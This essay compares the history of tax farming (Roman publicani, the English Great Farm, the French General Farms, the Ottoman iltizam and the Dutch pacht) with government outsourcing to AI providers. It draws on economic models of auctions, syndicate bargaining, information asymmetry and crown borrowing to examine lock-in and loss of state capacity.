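# What the history of tax farming suggests about outsourcing state functions to AI providers

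## What tax farming was, and what governments now buy from AI providers

In tax farming, a state leases the right to collect a particular tax to a private contractor, usually for a set number of years. The contractor, called a tax farmer, pays the state an agreed sum, the lease price, and keeps the rest of what it collects. The contract is called a tax farm. "Farm" in this sense is unrelated to agriculture and probably comes from the medieval Latin *firma*, a fixed payment or agreement. The Roman Republic, the Ottoman sultans and the kings of England and France raised money this way, and most of their successors eventually gave the work to salaried officials.

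Governments now buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems that draft letters, pick out suspicious benefit claims or carry out whole tasks. Many of these systems depend on an AI provider, a firm that builds or runs the underlying models. As in tax farming, the state keeps the legal authority while a contractor holds much of the practical knowledge. Tax farming lasted for centuries and left good records, so it offers some evidence about the possible results of dividing authority and knowledge this way.

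### Three ways to pay a collector

Suppose a merchant agrees to pay the king 100 for the right to collect a year's customs duties at one port. If the merchant collects 130 and spends 15 on clerks and boats, the profit is 15. If trade is poor and the merchant collects only 110, the merchant still owes the king 100 and, with the same expenses, loses 5. Economists call the merchant the residual claimant, the party that keeps whatever is left after fixed payments and costs.

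*Tax Collection in History* (Coşgel and Miceli, 2007) distinguishes three basic contracts by how the state pays the collector. Under a wage contract, the collector hands over all the revenue and receives a salary. Under a share contract, the collector and the state split the revenue in an agreed ratio. Under a rent contract, which is the tax farm proper, the collector pays the state a fixed sum and keeps the rest. The table applies each contract to the same port, with collection costs of 15 in each case. The salary and the share are invented for illustration.

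| Contract | Port yields 110 | Port yields 130 | Port yields 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of 15; state pays the costs | State 80, collector 15 | State 100, collector 15 | State 120, collector 15 |
| One-fifth share; collector pays the costs | State 88, collector 7 | State 104, collector 11 | State 120, collector 15 |
| Fixed rent of 100; collector pays the costs | State 100, collector −5 | State 100, collector 15 | State 100, collector 35 |

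When the state pays tax collectors a salary, it bears the risk of a bad year. When collectors keep a share of the revenue, both sides bear some of the risk, and when collectors pay the state a fixed rent, the risk falls on them. A salaried official gains nothing by catching one more smuggler, whereas a tax farmer who pays a fixed rent keeps all of the extra duty. The farmer also keeps any overcharge, which is one reason taxpayers so often hated tax farmers.

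Coşgel and Miceli base their theory on the fact that each contract requires the state to measure something different. To make a salary work, the state must monitor how hard the collector works. To take a share, it must verify how much money came in. To set a rent, it must estimate the tax base (the value of whatever it is taxing) or leave the estimate to bidders at an auction. According to the theory, share contracts were rare because checking the revenue was expensive. Prussia used them for excise taxes from the 1680s, but only in cities, where officials could count the money cheaply. Rents suited customs duties, which fluctuated with war and prices. Where the tax base barely changed, as with Ottoman poll taxes, officials used all three contracts almost interchangeably, which the theory also predicts.

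The rent was less fixed than the table suggests. Johnson and Koyama (2014), in *Tax farming and the origins of state capacity in England and France*, point out that the English and French crowns both reduced farmers' rents after wars and other shocks, so the king rarely received exactly the agreed amount. Farmers bore the ordinary risk of a bad year, but the crown bore some of the worst losses.

### What the ruler gained

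Historians usually give three reasons, some stronger than others, why a ruler would accept this bargain: money early, a predictable income and no staff to manage.

Tax farming did give governments money early. Balla and Johnson (2009) report in *Fiscal Crisis and Institutional Change in the Ottoman Empire and France* that Ottoman tax farmers, backed by guarantors, paid part of the auction price at the start and the rest in instalments. But Coşgel and Miceli object that a farmer who paid in advance had to borrow the money, quite possibly from the same lenders the ruler could have approached. The Dutch Republic, among others, also farmed taxes even though its provinces raised large loans at low interest from people who had no part in tax collection. A need for cash therefore cannot explain tax farming in general, although Johnson and Koyama make a good case that it shaped what happened in England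 and France after 1600.

The argument from predictable income has a similar weakness. A treasury that drew on many taxes in many regions could absorb a bad year at one port more easily than a single merchant, who might go bankrupt. Still, tax farmers did sometimes insure the state against bad years. White (2004), in *From privatized to government‐administered tax collection*, finds that the farmers who ran France's largest tax farm in the eighteenth century absorbed fluctuations and earned high returns, so the crown got some protection but paid well for it.

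The saving on staff looks like the strongest of the three. Early modern rulers found it very hard to supervise officials in distant ports and towns, and unsupervised officials stole or took bribes. A tax farmer who had promised a fixed sum had a strong incentive to prevent these losses. Historians whom Johnson and Koyama cite agree that Elizabeth I got more from the customs she leased to farmers than she had ever got from direct collection by the state's salaried officials. Tax farmers still needed some oversight, and Ottoman bureaucrats regularly checked their accounts.

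### The main cases

Five cases supply most of the history that matters here.

- **Rome.** The Republic auctioned tax contracts from as early as the third century BC. The contractors, known as *publicani*, went on to collect taxes across the provinces, and emperors from Augustus onwards reformed the system.
- **England.** The crown introduced competitive farming of the customs in 1568 and began merging the farms into a single Great Farm in 1604. It took the customs back in 1671 and the excise, a tax on goods traded inside the country, in 1683.
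- **France.** In the early 1500s the crown leased out small farms, parish by parish. By 1681 one company, the General Farms, held them all, and it lasted until the Revolution suppressed it in 1790. The farms brought in perhaps 45 percent of the crown's ordinary revenue between 1662 and 1773, a figure that Johnson and Koyama treat as an upper limit.
- **The Ottoman Empire.** Under the *iltizam* system the state auctioned contracts of one to three years, mainly for revenues that were hard to forecast or collect, such as mines, salt works and customs. In 1527–28 these farms supplied about 20 percent of revenue in Anatolia and 80 percent in Egypt. From 1695 the sultan converted many of them into *malikane*, which the farmer held for life.
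- **The Dutch Republic.** The *pacht* was a small farm, typically covering one tax in one district for six months or a year. Riots against the farmers broke out in 1748, and over the following years the province of Holland turned collection into a more or less public service, as the Leiden University chapter *Taxes, Political Corruption and Moral Reform* recounts.

A Dutch tax farmer with a six-month lease on one district had to outbid rivals again within the year, whereas France's General Farms negotiated its lease directly with the crown and faced no rival bidders. Johnson and Koyama call the French arrangement "cabal tax farming", and it is also known as syndicate farming. The comparison with AI outsourcing will depend a good deal on which of the two a government's AI contracts resemble.

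### What governments buy from AI providers

Government AI falls roughly into three layers, which differ in how much of the state's own work the software does.

General assistants are the closest to ordinary office software. An official asks a chatbot to summarise a file or draft a reply, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. US federal agencies have had to keep inventories of their AI uses since a 2020 executive order, and a 2023 order added reporting duties for systems that affect people's rights or safety. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* finds that the scale and pace of use still vary widely between agencies.

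Systems that sort cases or detect fraud are closer to the decision itself, because they rank tax returns for audit or flag benefit claims that look suspicious, and so determine whom an official looks at. *Outsourced & Automated* (2023), by the American privacy organisation EPIC, describes state and local governments using private companies' tools to detect fraud, predict crime and allocate public benefits. Over 70 percent of tax administrations told the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in its 2024 survey that they use AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *An AI-Powered Automated Tax Code Must Uphold Core Principles* (2025). Estonia, for example, gives taxpayers a behaviour rating based on their own data and public records. The OECD figure, as reported, does not distinguish systems that tax offices built themselves from those they bought.

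This kind of work is closely tied to the state's coercive power, so Hasen Nezhad Nisi, Daly and Dechesne include limits on that power, along with human oversight, in their guidelines for tax authorities. Payment terms also matter. The US agency that runs Medicare uses AI in a programme that reviews requests for medical services. Critics quoted in Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* say the programme in effect puts a bounty on denying care. A bounty gives whoever earns it much the same motive as a share contract gave a tax collector.

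Agents go further and take actions. An agent is software that is given a goal and access to other systems, and works through the steps itself. In a benefits office, it might request a missing document, update the claimant's record and send the decision letter. Autonomous weapons are the most extreme example in this layer. Early in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use its tools for such weapons.

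A tax farmer dealt with individual taxpayers and made them pay. Agents come closest to that role. Sorting systems perform part of it, and assistants very little, at least while officials still read what the assistants write.

### How much the US federal government spends

Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) counts 1,743 federal contracts that mention AI between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had obligated, or legally committed, $7.2 billion under these contracts. That is less than a tenth of the $91.8 billion the contracts would be worth if agencies used them in full. Neither figure measures annual spending.

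Growth has been steep since the 2024 edition of the count, which put obligations at $675 million and potential value at $4.6 billion (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026, *Federal AI Spending in 2026*). The Department of Defense accounts for 98.9 percent of the current potential value, so the headline figure is a poor guide to what benefits offices or tax authorities buy.

The market research firm Deltek, in *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024*, finds about $5.6 billion of AI obligations over those three fiscal years, including $1.6 billion from civilian agencies. That total is far higher than the $675 million in the 2024 count, and civilian agencies account for a much larger share of it. The gap is presumably due to different definitions of an AI contract. A count of contracts that mention AI will also rise as officials and vendors use the term more freely, so some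 of the recent growth may be relabeling.

By total contract value, the largest suppliers are Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC, while 87 percent of vendors hold only one or two contracts. Several of the large firms assemble systems for agencies and may use other companies' models, so this kind of contract data can miss the AI provider a system depends on. Most of the potential value is in contracts that pay the vendor's costs or depend on future orders. The state pays the contractor, the reverse of tax farming, and under a cost-based contract it also bears much of the financial risk.

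### State capacity and the four mechanisms

Both cases affect state capacity, a state's own ability to carry out its decisions through its staff, records, skills and authority. A state can get a job done without this ability. The king in the port example receives 100 whether or not anyone in the treasury knows how to run a customs house. Lacking it matters when the state wants to do something that the contractor controls. President Hosni Mubarak had to rely on private service providers to shut down Egypt's internet on the eve of the Arab Spring, according to Noema's *The Sensitive Politics Of Information For Digital States*.

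Contracting out does not always weaken the state. Johnson and Koyama argue that syndicate farming, despite its faults, pushed the English and French crowns to build capacity they would otherwise have neglected. They and the other historians of tax farming named above published between 2004 and 2014, before governments bought AI on anything near today's scale, so anyone drawing the parallel has to test it one mechanism at a time. Four mechanisms matter most.

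Information asymmetry arises first. The contractor knows something about the work, its cost or its yield that the state does not. A king could not easily learn what a port was worth, and an agency may find it just as hard to learn how well a fraud detector performs.

A buyer is locked in when changing suppliers would cost so much that it stays even on bad terms. French and English rulers came to depend on their tax farmers for loans as well as taxes. An agency whose records, procedures and staff training all fit one AI product might come to depend on that product's provider.

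Political capture is a contractor's influence over the officials who are supposed to set its terms and supervise it. By the 1770s, the investors in the General Farms included the king. In *The political economy of digital government*, Margetts and Dunleavy (2024) credit Silicon Valley firms with driving public management's turn to data science and AI.

Reclaiming a function means that the state performs it itself again. England took back customs collection about a century after competitive farming began, while in France reclaiming took a revolution. An agency that wanted to take back work done by an AI system would need staff who understood the work and a model it could run itself, perhaps an open-weight model, whose trained parameters can be downloaded and run without its maker's involvement.

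## What rulers could not see about their own taxes

A ruler who leased out a tax usually did not know how much a competent collector could raise from a given port or province, or how the collector treated the people who paid. The first information asymmetry cost the treasury money, and the second harmed taxpayers in ways a ruler might never notice if the rent arrived on time.

### The cost of watching officials

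Economists call a ruler a principal and a tax collector an agent, because the ruler depends on the collector's work but cannot observe all of it. Kiser (1994), in *Markets and Hierarchies in Early Modern Tax Systems*, applied this idea to the choice between salaried officials and tax farmers. A ruler has to pay others to supervise salaried officials, while tax farmers already have a reason to work because they owe a fixed rent and keep whatever they collect beyond it. Rulers with weak control over their officials should therefore have preferred farming.

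Under a rent contract, the winning bid falls short of the farm's full value because bidders know what the farm is worth to them and the government does not. *Optimal Rent Extraction in Pre-Industrial England and France* (Priks 2005) weighs this loss against the cost of supervision. Direct collection avoids the loss, but the government must then spend money to stop officials from stealing. In Priks's model, the government farms the tax when supervision is expensive and collects it directly otherwise.

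England and France seem to fit. In the sixteenth century the journey from Paris to Lyon took three weeks, and in 1765 travelling from Paris to the edges of the kingdom still took ten to sixteen days. England had better roads and waterways. More of its people also lived in towns, where businesses kept records that an official could check. In 1700, 13.3 percent of the population of England and Wales lived in cities of at least 10,000, against 9.2 percent in France. England moved to salaried collectors about a century before France did. But two countries are a small sample. They also came to differ in how cheaply their governments could borrow, which Priks includes in the same model, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

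Coşgel and Miceli object that supervision costs cannot explain why governments farmed some taxes and not others that were just as hard to supervise. Watching the collector at a salt mine was probably no easier than watching the collector of a tax on blacksmiths. But governments were more likely to farm out the salt tax, because bidders could use the mine's accounts to estimate what the tax would bring in, whereas valuing many small, scattered forges took a great deal of work.

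In their model, tax revenue is R = f(e)B, where B is the tax base, e is the collector's effort, measured in money, and f rises with effort at a decreasing rate. Leaving share contracts aside, the government can either pay a fixed sum m to measure the base before collection and charge the collector a rent, or employ the collector on a salary and pay s for each unit of effort it supervises.

A tax farmer who knows the tax base, B, increases his effort until one more coin's worth of effort brings in just one more coin of tax, so f′(e)B = 1. He therefore works harder in a busy year than in a quiet one. A ruler who employs officials has to fix their effort without knowing the base, so he sets it for an average year. He also sets it lower because supervision adds a cost, s, to each unit of effort. The condition becomes f′(e)E[B] = 1 + s, where E[B] is the average base.

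In an invented example, the base is 8 in a quiet year and 12 in a busy one, each equally likely, and f(e) is twice the square root of effort. The farmer spends 64 to collect 128 in the quiet year and 144 to collect 288 in the busy one. The average after costs is 104, all of which a ruler who knows the base can take as rent. With a supervision cost of 0.1 per unit of effort, officials put in about 83 units every year and leave the ruler an average of about 91. Farming is therefore the better choice if measuring the base costs less than about 13. Even free supervision would raise the officials' figure only to 100, because they would still put in the same effort in both years. The farmer's ability to adjust effort is worth more when the base varies more.

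Local merchants can often estimate what a tax will yield better than a treasury official could. According to Coşgel and Miceli, leaving the estimate to bidders works at least as well as a government survey, provided that the bidders compete hard enough to bid away the advantage their knowledge gives them.

### How an auction sets a price

Johnson and Koyama work out what that competition is worth. They start with a crown that wants revenue and does not need to borrow. Several potential farmers could collect the tax, each at a different cost. Much of the difference comes from local knowledge. They suggest that a noble from Bordeaux could manage the farm on the region's wine trade more easily than a noble from Auvergne, so he would value it more. The crown doesn't know any of these costs, though each candidate knows his own. If the crown collected the tax itself, its costs would be as high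 as those of the least efficient candidate.

The crown then holds an ascending auction, in which each bidder drops out when the price passes what the farm is worth to him. Bidding stops when the last rival gives up, so the most efficient collector wins and pays the second-highest valuation. The crown finds the best collector without inspecting anyone's accounts, but it does not learn what the farm is worth to him, and he keeps the difference between that value and the price.

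Suppose the farm is worth between 60 and 100 to each bidder, with every value equally likely, and it is worth 60 to the crown if the crown collects the tax itself. With nine bidders, the valuations on average divide the range into ten equal gaps of 4, so the highest is 96 and the second-highest, which sets the price, is 92. With three bidders, the gaps are 10 and the expected price is 80. With two, it is about 73. The expected price with n bidders is 100 − 80/(n + 1).

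The crown could instead deal with a single syndicate. Johnson and Koyama assume that a syndicate collects at the average cost, which makes the farm worth 80 in this example. They divide the gain using the Nash solution, a standard rule from bargaining theory. Here it gives each side what it would have without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds. Without a deal, the crown collects for itself and gets 60, while the syndicate gets nothing. A deal adds 20, so the crown receives 70 and the syndicate keeps 10.

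| How the crown allocates the farm | Worth to the collector | Crown receives | Collector keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction with nine bidders | 96 | 92 | 4 |
| Auction with three bidders | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Auction with two bidders | 86.7 | 73.3 | 13.3 |
| Bargain with one syndicate | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Direct collection | 60 | 60 | – |

The crown gets more from even two genuine rivals than from the syndicate. It gets 22 less from the syndicate than from nine bidders, but the syndicate keeps only 6 more than the winning bidder did. The other 16 is lost because an average collector has replaced the best one.

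That result depends heavily on the assumptions made about the syndicate. If the syndicate adopted its best member's methods and valued the farm at 96, the same bargaining rule would give the crown 78 and the syndicate 18. The crown would then do better than with two bidders, though still worse than with three. Johnson and Koyama's general proof that a crown that does not need loans should prefer an auction relies on there being many bidders.

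The number of bidders also explains why Priks can treat the auction as the weak point of tax farming while Johnson and Koyama treat it as the solution. The crown misses out on 4 when there are nine bidders and on more than 13 when there are two.

Some governments understood this. According to a 1576 letter to Lord Burghley, Elizabeth I's chief minister, the queen was delaying a decision on the customs until she had all the offers and could choose the highest. In Holland, representatives of other cities supervised the auctions to prevent fraud. The historian Wantje Fritschy, whom Johnson and Koyama quote, thinks Dutch tax farmers' profit margins were probably modest, especially in the seventeenth century, because the farms were small and competition for them was open.

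A crown that auctions the right to collect its taxes has less reason to learn how they work. In Johnson and Koyama's model, making taxes and measures uniform lowers the cost of collection, but the crown gains less from this when auctions already select the cheapest collector. The treasury learns a price from each auction but may learn nothing about how the tax works. Past prices can guide a later negotiation, as Coşgel and Miceli note, but only while conditions stay much the same.

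### What France lost when the auctions ended

Competitive bidding for French tax farms became less important even before the auctions stopped, as the crown merged small farms into larger ones. Between 1600 and 1656, the largest farm brought in a third of all farm revenue. After 1661, Louis XIV's finance minister, Jean-Baptiste Colbert, combined the main farms and negotiated with one group of financiers, largely because the crown needed their loans. *The Cost of Credibility* (Johnson, 2006) argues that later ministers found it increasingly hard to get the full value of the farms because they no longer had rival bids to go by.

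The farmers' profits give some idea of what the ministers missed. In some years the General Farmers earned as much as 37 percent on their investment, well above the return on comparable investments, and the average profit on their leases was 19 percent. Johnson takes both figures from *France's Slow Transition from Privatized to Government-Administered Tax Collection* (White 2001).

At first, though, ending the auctions had the opposite effect to the one in the worked example. Between 1661 and 1675 the real value of farm revenue rose fourfold, although neither trade nor tax rates increased much. Johnson argues that bidders had offered less because earlier kings had broken leases and refused to repay farmers' loans, and that farmers were willing to pay more once they were strong enough to protect their leases. Bids in the early seventeenth-century auctions were therefore a poor guide to what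 the taxes would yield, since they also reflected fear of the king. Losing the auctions probably did more harm later, as the old prices went out of date.

Legay's *Bénéfices (de la Ferme générale)* gives total profits for the last three leases: 55.5 million livres for the lease that began in 1774, about 46 million for 1780 and an estimated 24.6 million for 1787, which the Revolution cut short. The profit on the six-year 1774 lease averaged a little over 9 million a year, or about 6 percent of the 152 million that the farmers owed the crown annually. This 6 percent is a margin on the rent, whereas White's 37 percent is a return on the farmers' own capital, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

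Ministers knew they were losing revenue to the farmers and tried to recover it afterwards. Machault d'Arnouville taxed the farmers' profits at 10 percent from 1748. In 1759 Étienne de Silhouette demanded half of the profits and failed to get it. The abbé Terray imposed a 30 percent tax and raised the price of the 1774 lease by 20 million livres a year, about 15 percent above the 1768 price. The farmers still made 55.5 million livres. The old price may well have been too low, although tax rates had also risen between the two leases.

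The crown then gave up the profits tax in return for a share of whatever the farmers collected above the lease price. It took half of the first 4 million, 40 percent of the next 4 million, 30 percent of the 4 million after that and 20 percent of the rest. From a surplus of 14 million it would have received 5.2 million. This made the lease partly a share contract, so the crown had to verify the receipts as well as agree on a price. A former employee of the company later alleged that the finance minister Calonne had set the 1787 threshold very low so that the farmers could hope to exceed it.

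Ministers apparently relied on the tax farmers for the figures behind each lease. In *Rapport, présenté par Dupin au nom des comités de sûreté générale*, Dupin de Beaumont told the revolutionary Convention on 5 May 1794 that the sixty farmers met before each new lease to agree on how to mislead the minister. He said they gave the minister tables of gross receipts over nine years, average expenses and the resulting net yield. He accused them of padding the expenses with interest of 10 and 6 percent that they paid themselves, and so lowering the rent by about 5.1 million livres a year.

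His report is an indictment, and 28 tax farmers went to the guillotine that year, so it is weak evidence of fraud. But it does record their defence. The farmers agreed that they had counted the interest as a running cost and deducted it from the lease price, but insisted that their leases allowed this and that ministers knew. If they were right, the minister had accepted a generous definition of costs. Either way, the crown was bargaining over figures the farmers had prepared.

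White concludes that the arrangement left the crown with lower revenue. But the farmers' high profits were partly payment for lending the crown money and bearing some of its risk, not just a result of the crown's ignorance. In England, the early Stuart crown did not even try to get the highest possible rent. Johnson and Koyama cite the historian Robert Ashton, who thought the crown chose to accept a low rent in return for the farmers' new services. The French average of 19 percent likewise includes both payment for such services and whatever the farmers gained by knowing more than the minister.

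### Did rulers farm taxes to avoid risk?

An older explanation is that rulers wanted a predictable income, and the farmer's profit was the insurance premium they paid for it. This explanation doesn't depend on hidden information. In his 1958 history of the General Farms, George Matthews counted the desire for a predictable income among the main reasons for tax farming in France.

Johnson and Koyama reply that this insurance failed when kings most needed it, as the rebates after wars and other shocks show. They add that nothing suggests English kings became more or less afraid of risk in 1604, 1671 or 1683, when the crown reorganised its farms or ended them. A wish for safe income also doesn't explain why a ruler would auction farms in one century and bargain with a syndicate in the next. Coşgel and Miceli point out that a rent was never entirely safe, because the farmer might default.

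Coşgel and Miceli's model predicts that rulers will tend to farm volatile taxes such as customs even if nobody minds risk, so this pattern is not by itself good evidence for the insurance theory. In the example with a base of 8 or 12, the farmer gains because he adjusts his effort to the year. Coşgel and Miceli use the same reasoning to explain the spread of farming in the late sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, arguing that population growth, inflation and political turmoil made tax bases less predictable. They infer the greater volatility from those conditions and do not measure it.

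Rebates are therefore a better test than volatility, but still an incomplete one, because they show only that kings lacked full insurance and may still have had partial insurance. The General Farmers did absorb fluctuations, and White's 2001 paper lists the crown's inability to do so itself among the reasons it kept farming out taxes for so long. Risk probably explains some of the farmers' return, but little of the change in how rulers organised the farms.

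Rebates also brought the information problem back, because the crown had to judge how much the farmers had lost, and the farmers kept the books. Dupin complains about a similar payment of 4.4 million livres, which the farmers obtained in 1786 as compensation for customs duties the crown had removed from their lease three years earlier. In his view, the lease gave them no right to it.

### How collectors treated taxpayers

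A ruler could auction a tax, collect the rent and even grant a rebate without learning anything about the taxpayers. The wrong bidder might also win. For the farm worth between 60 and 100, an honest collector who valued it at 96 would lose to a less efficient one who valued it at 90 but expected to extract another 10 from the taxpayers. Johnson and Koyama leave this possibility out, since their bidders differ only in their collection costs.

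Jaaidane (2019), in *The Transition from Tax farming to Public Tax Collection*, models the tax farmer as both a law enforcer and a collector. The rent works like a debt. The ruler does not inspect a farmer who pays in full. If the farmer cannot pay, the ruler bears the cost of an audit, which in practice might mean a military or police expedition, and seizes everything collected. This keeps supervision cheap, but a farmer who meets the rent through extortion is never audited.

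Jaaidane then asks how heavily different authorities would tax. A benevolent government raises only what it needs to pay for enforcement. A king who wants the largest possible profit sets a higher tax and hunts harder for evaders, and a private farmer, who keeps everything above the rent, makes the same choices as that king. In real leases the ruler often fixed the rate, so a farmer could overreach only through assessment and enforcement. Still, the model gives reason to doubt that abuse was simply a failure of monitoring, because better information about a farmer's conduct helps taxpayers only if the ruler wants to protect them.

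The Roman Republic lacked the means to check its tax farmers, and often the will. It auctioned its tax contracts to the *publicani*, but Gutiérrez and Martínez‑Esteller (2022) point out in *Tax collection in the Roman Empire* that it kept no census or land register in the provinces, so officials had little to compare a collector's demands with. The tax laws gave only guidelines, and the magistrate in charge could modify the contracts.

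The governor was supposed to oversee the *publicani*. He had almost absolute power in his province, very few staff and no salary, and he could profit from the post only until his term ended. Many governors joined the tax farmers in plundering their provinces or ignored the plunder. The standard example is Gaius Verres, the governor of Sicily, although Cicero's account, like Dupin's, is a prosecutor's. Salaried officials were not an obvious remedy, since Rome had no provincial tax administration to employ them, and it may have trusted the *publicani* more than its own governors.

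Gutiérrez and Martínez-Esteller judge that tax farming brought Rome good revenue for a long time while it impoverished the provinces. Rome had stopped taxing its own citizens in 167 BC, so the burden fell mainly on people with little say in Rome. They write that the Senate either could not create an adequate monitoring system or had no interest in one.

Kiser and Kane (2007), in *The Perils of Privatization*, put more weight on rulers' own interests. They argue that tax farming became more exploitative in the late Roman Republic mainly because the Senate was many principals rather than one, its members moved in and out of the posts they were meant to control, and some had invested in the tax farms.

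It is hard to tell how much the missing records mattered by themselves, because the emperors changed several things at once. Augustus introduced provincial censuses and sent his own agents to supervise collection, but he also replaced a divided Senate with one ruler. Gutiérrez and Martínez-Esteller report that abuses then fell sharply. For some new taxes, the farmers now paid the state a percentage of what they collected, an arrangement the state could not have enforced without supervisors to check the receipts.

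Charles I of England had little reason to object to what his customs farmers did, because he depended on them for money to govern without calling Parliament. In 1641 Parliament fined the farmers £150,000 for helping him raise what it considered illegal taxes.

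## How lending made tax farmers hard to replace

Many rulers, including Charles I, borrowed from the people who collected their taxes, a practice economic historians call inside finance. The usual loan was an anticipation, an advance on taxes the farmer had not yet collected. Balla and Johnson explain that in France, the farmer paid the king part of the rent early and recovered the money by paying less later.

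These loans help explain why the English and French crowns gave up auctions that should have paid them more. In the example of the farm worth between 60 and 100, an auction with nine bidders brought the crown 92, while a bargain with a syndicate brought only 70. But the auction's winner had eight rivals ready to take his place, so a king who owed him money could cancel the lease, refuse to repay the loan and lease the farm to someone else.

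### Why the winner of an auction could not lend safely

Johnson and Koyama divide each lease into two halves. In the first half, the crown receives its rent plus a loan, x, which the farmer expects to recover from the payments he owes in the second. At the midpoint, the crown can either honour the lease or break it, keep x and auction the second half to the other bidders. The crown gains by defaulting whenever x is larger than the resulting drop in rent.

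With nine bidders, the farm was worth 96 to the winner, 92 to the runner-up and 88 to the third man. The winner agreed to pay 92, or 46 for each half. If the king throws him out, the runner-up can get the second half for 44, just enough to outbid the third man. The king loses only 2, so any loan above 2 is unsafe. With three bidders the limit rises to 5. More competition therefore raises the crown's rent but reduces how much it can safely be lent. Johnson and Koyama model the second auction a little differently, with bidders learning from one another's bids, but they also find that the cost of default falls towards zero as the number of bidders grows.

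Johnson and Koyama argue that a king's need for a good reputation among lenders does not solve this problem, because a single farmer cannot punish him for defaulting while others are willing to take over the vacant lease. They accept, from earlier work on government debt, that a group of lenders can protect itself if all of them agree to withhold money after a default. It is difficult to get competitors to act together, but a syndicate that holds the whole farm has already done so.

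### How much a syndicate could lend

A king who breaks with a syndicate has no other bidder to turn to and must collect the tax himself. Johnson and Koyama assume that the syndicate refuses to deal with him again. In the example, the farm is worth 80 to the syndicate and 60 to the crown, and the crown receives 70 per lease. A king who defaults loses 5 in the second half of the current lease, because he collects 30 himself instead of receiving 35 from the syndicate. He also loses 10 in every later lease.

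The weight he gives those later losses depends on his patience, d, which is the value he puts today on receiving 1 in the next lease. If d is 0.9, a loss of 10 in the next lease counts as 9 today, the same loss one lease later counts as 8.1, and the endless series adds up to 90. With the immediate loss of 5, default costs him 95, so he gains from it only if he owes more than that.

The general condition is that a loan x is safe if

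d ≥ (x − D)/(x + D),

where D is a quarter of the gap between the farm's worth to the syndicate and its worth to the crown. Here the gap is 20 and D is 5, so a loan of 95 requires a patience of 90/100, or exactly 0.9.

| King's patience (d) | Largest safe loan if the gap is 20 | Largest safe loan if the gap is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 95 | 190 |
| 0.95 | 195 | 390 |

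Doubling the gap doubles the amount the syndicate can safely lend. If the crown could collect the tax as well as the syndicate, the gap would be zero and no loan would be safe, no matter how patient the king was. The king's dependence on the syndicate protects its money, much as collateral would. A syndicate that had lent heavily therefore had good reason to stay hard to replace, and to worry about anything that made direct collection easier, such as more uniform taxes.

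The size of the safe loan also depends on patience, which tends to fall in wartime. If d falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the safe loan drops from 95 to 45, so a syndicate that had lent 90 in peacetime would have lent twice the safe amount just as the king was asking for more.

Default becomes tempting at a loan of 95, but the crown could not repay that much from the 35 it is due in the second half of a lease. Such a loan would have to run over several leases. Charles I borrowed in roughly this way, but Johnson and Koyama's two-period contract does not cover it.

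The syndicate's threat is also weaker than the formula implies. After a default, both sides would gain from a new deal, since the king would get 70 instead of 60 and the syndicate would get 10 instead of nothing. Johnson and Koyama acknowledge this and suggest that the farmers might lend to the king again but keep a larger share of the revenue as a penalty, which would produce cycles of default and renewed lending.

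A more serious gap is that the model shows which arrangement will support a loan but takes the king's need to borrow as given. At a patience of 0.9, switching from nine bidders to a syndicate costs him 22 in every lease, or 220 in today's terms. In return he can borrow at most 95, which he has to repay. A king that patient would do better to keep the auction and save.

The switch is easier to understand if the king was losing a war, because he may then have been willing to pay almost anything for immediate cash. A king with a record of breaking leases was also probably not being offered 92 in the first place, which fits the rise in French farm revenue once the auctions ended.

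### Broken leases in France

French kings had trouble borrowing from anyone else. In 1527 Francis I had Jacques de Beaune, his superintendent of finances and one of his creditors, executed. Francis also tried saving. *Standardizing the Fiscal State* (Johnson and Koyama 2012), an early draft of their article, describes a chest he had bolted to the floor of the Louvre, with slots for coins and keys held by four different people. His wars against the Habsburgs used up the savings. The crown's first large attempt to borrow from outside financiers, the Grand Parti of Lyon, had failed by 1559, and for the next century and a half the crown borrowed mainly from insiders.

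Between 1614 and 1656, the tax farmers' recorded advances ranged from 50 to 130 percent of their lease prices. The records are incomplete, so the true figures may be higher. Johnson reports that advances averaged 1.27 million livres in the 1620s and 4.29 million in the 1640s, after France entered the Thirty Years' War.

That is a lot of lending for a period in which the crown still auctioned its farms. Under the simplest version of the theory, there should have been almost none. Part of the reason is that the farms were no longer small. The two largest brought in about half of all farm revenue in these years, so the crown could not replace their holders as easily as a farmer in a single parish. Farmers also seem to have bid less to allow for the risk of lending to the king. Auctions apparently made these loans dangerous and expensive but did not stop them altogether.

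It is harder to say how dangerous, because the published accounts disagree about the share of leases that the crown or the farmers broke between 1598 and 1655. Johnson and Koyama write that only a third ran their full length, while Johnson's earlier article says that more than a third ended early. Balla and Johnson give the most specific count, with broken leases at 26 of the 68 largest farms, or 38 percent. All of these figures come from different pages of the same book by the historian Françoise Bayard. Johnson and Koyama add that a fifth of the farms had their leases broken more than 40 percent of the time, which would be surprisingly few if most leases failed. The claim that more than a third were broken is probably right, and the statement that only a third ran their full length looks like a mistake.

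Contracts for the biggest farms ended early much more often. On the *aides*, the sales taxes that fell mainly on wine and spirits, 64.7 percent did. In 1623 the crown had borrowed at least 1.3 million livres against about 2.3 million of expected revenue from these taxes. This fits the idea that large debts tempted the king to default, but the count does not separate royal defaults from other failures, such as a farmer's bankruptcy or a quarrel among his partners.

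Antoine Feydeau's case is clearer. He held most of the *aides* and salt taxes between 1619 and 1623 and lent the king large sums. In 1623 the crown threatened to default on its debts to him unless he signed a worse lease, and he signed. Three years later, under pressure to lend the king still more, he fled the country, and the king confiscated his property.

### From many farms to one company

The crown had been merging farms since the failure at Lyon. It combined the main salt taxes between 1578 and 1598, the customs of the central provinces in 1598, and the sales taxes in 1604. The combined customs kept the name *Cinq Grosses Fermes*, or Five Great Farms, from the five separate customs farms that Legay's *Provinces des Cinq grosses fermes* lists as their origin.

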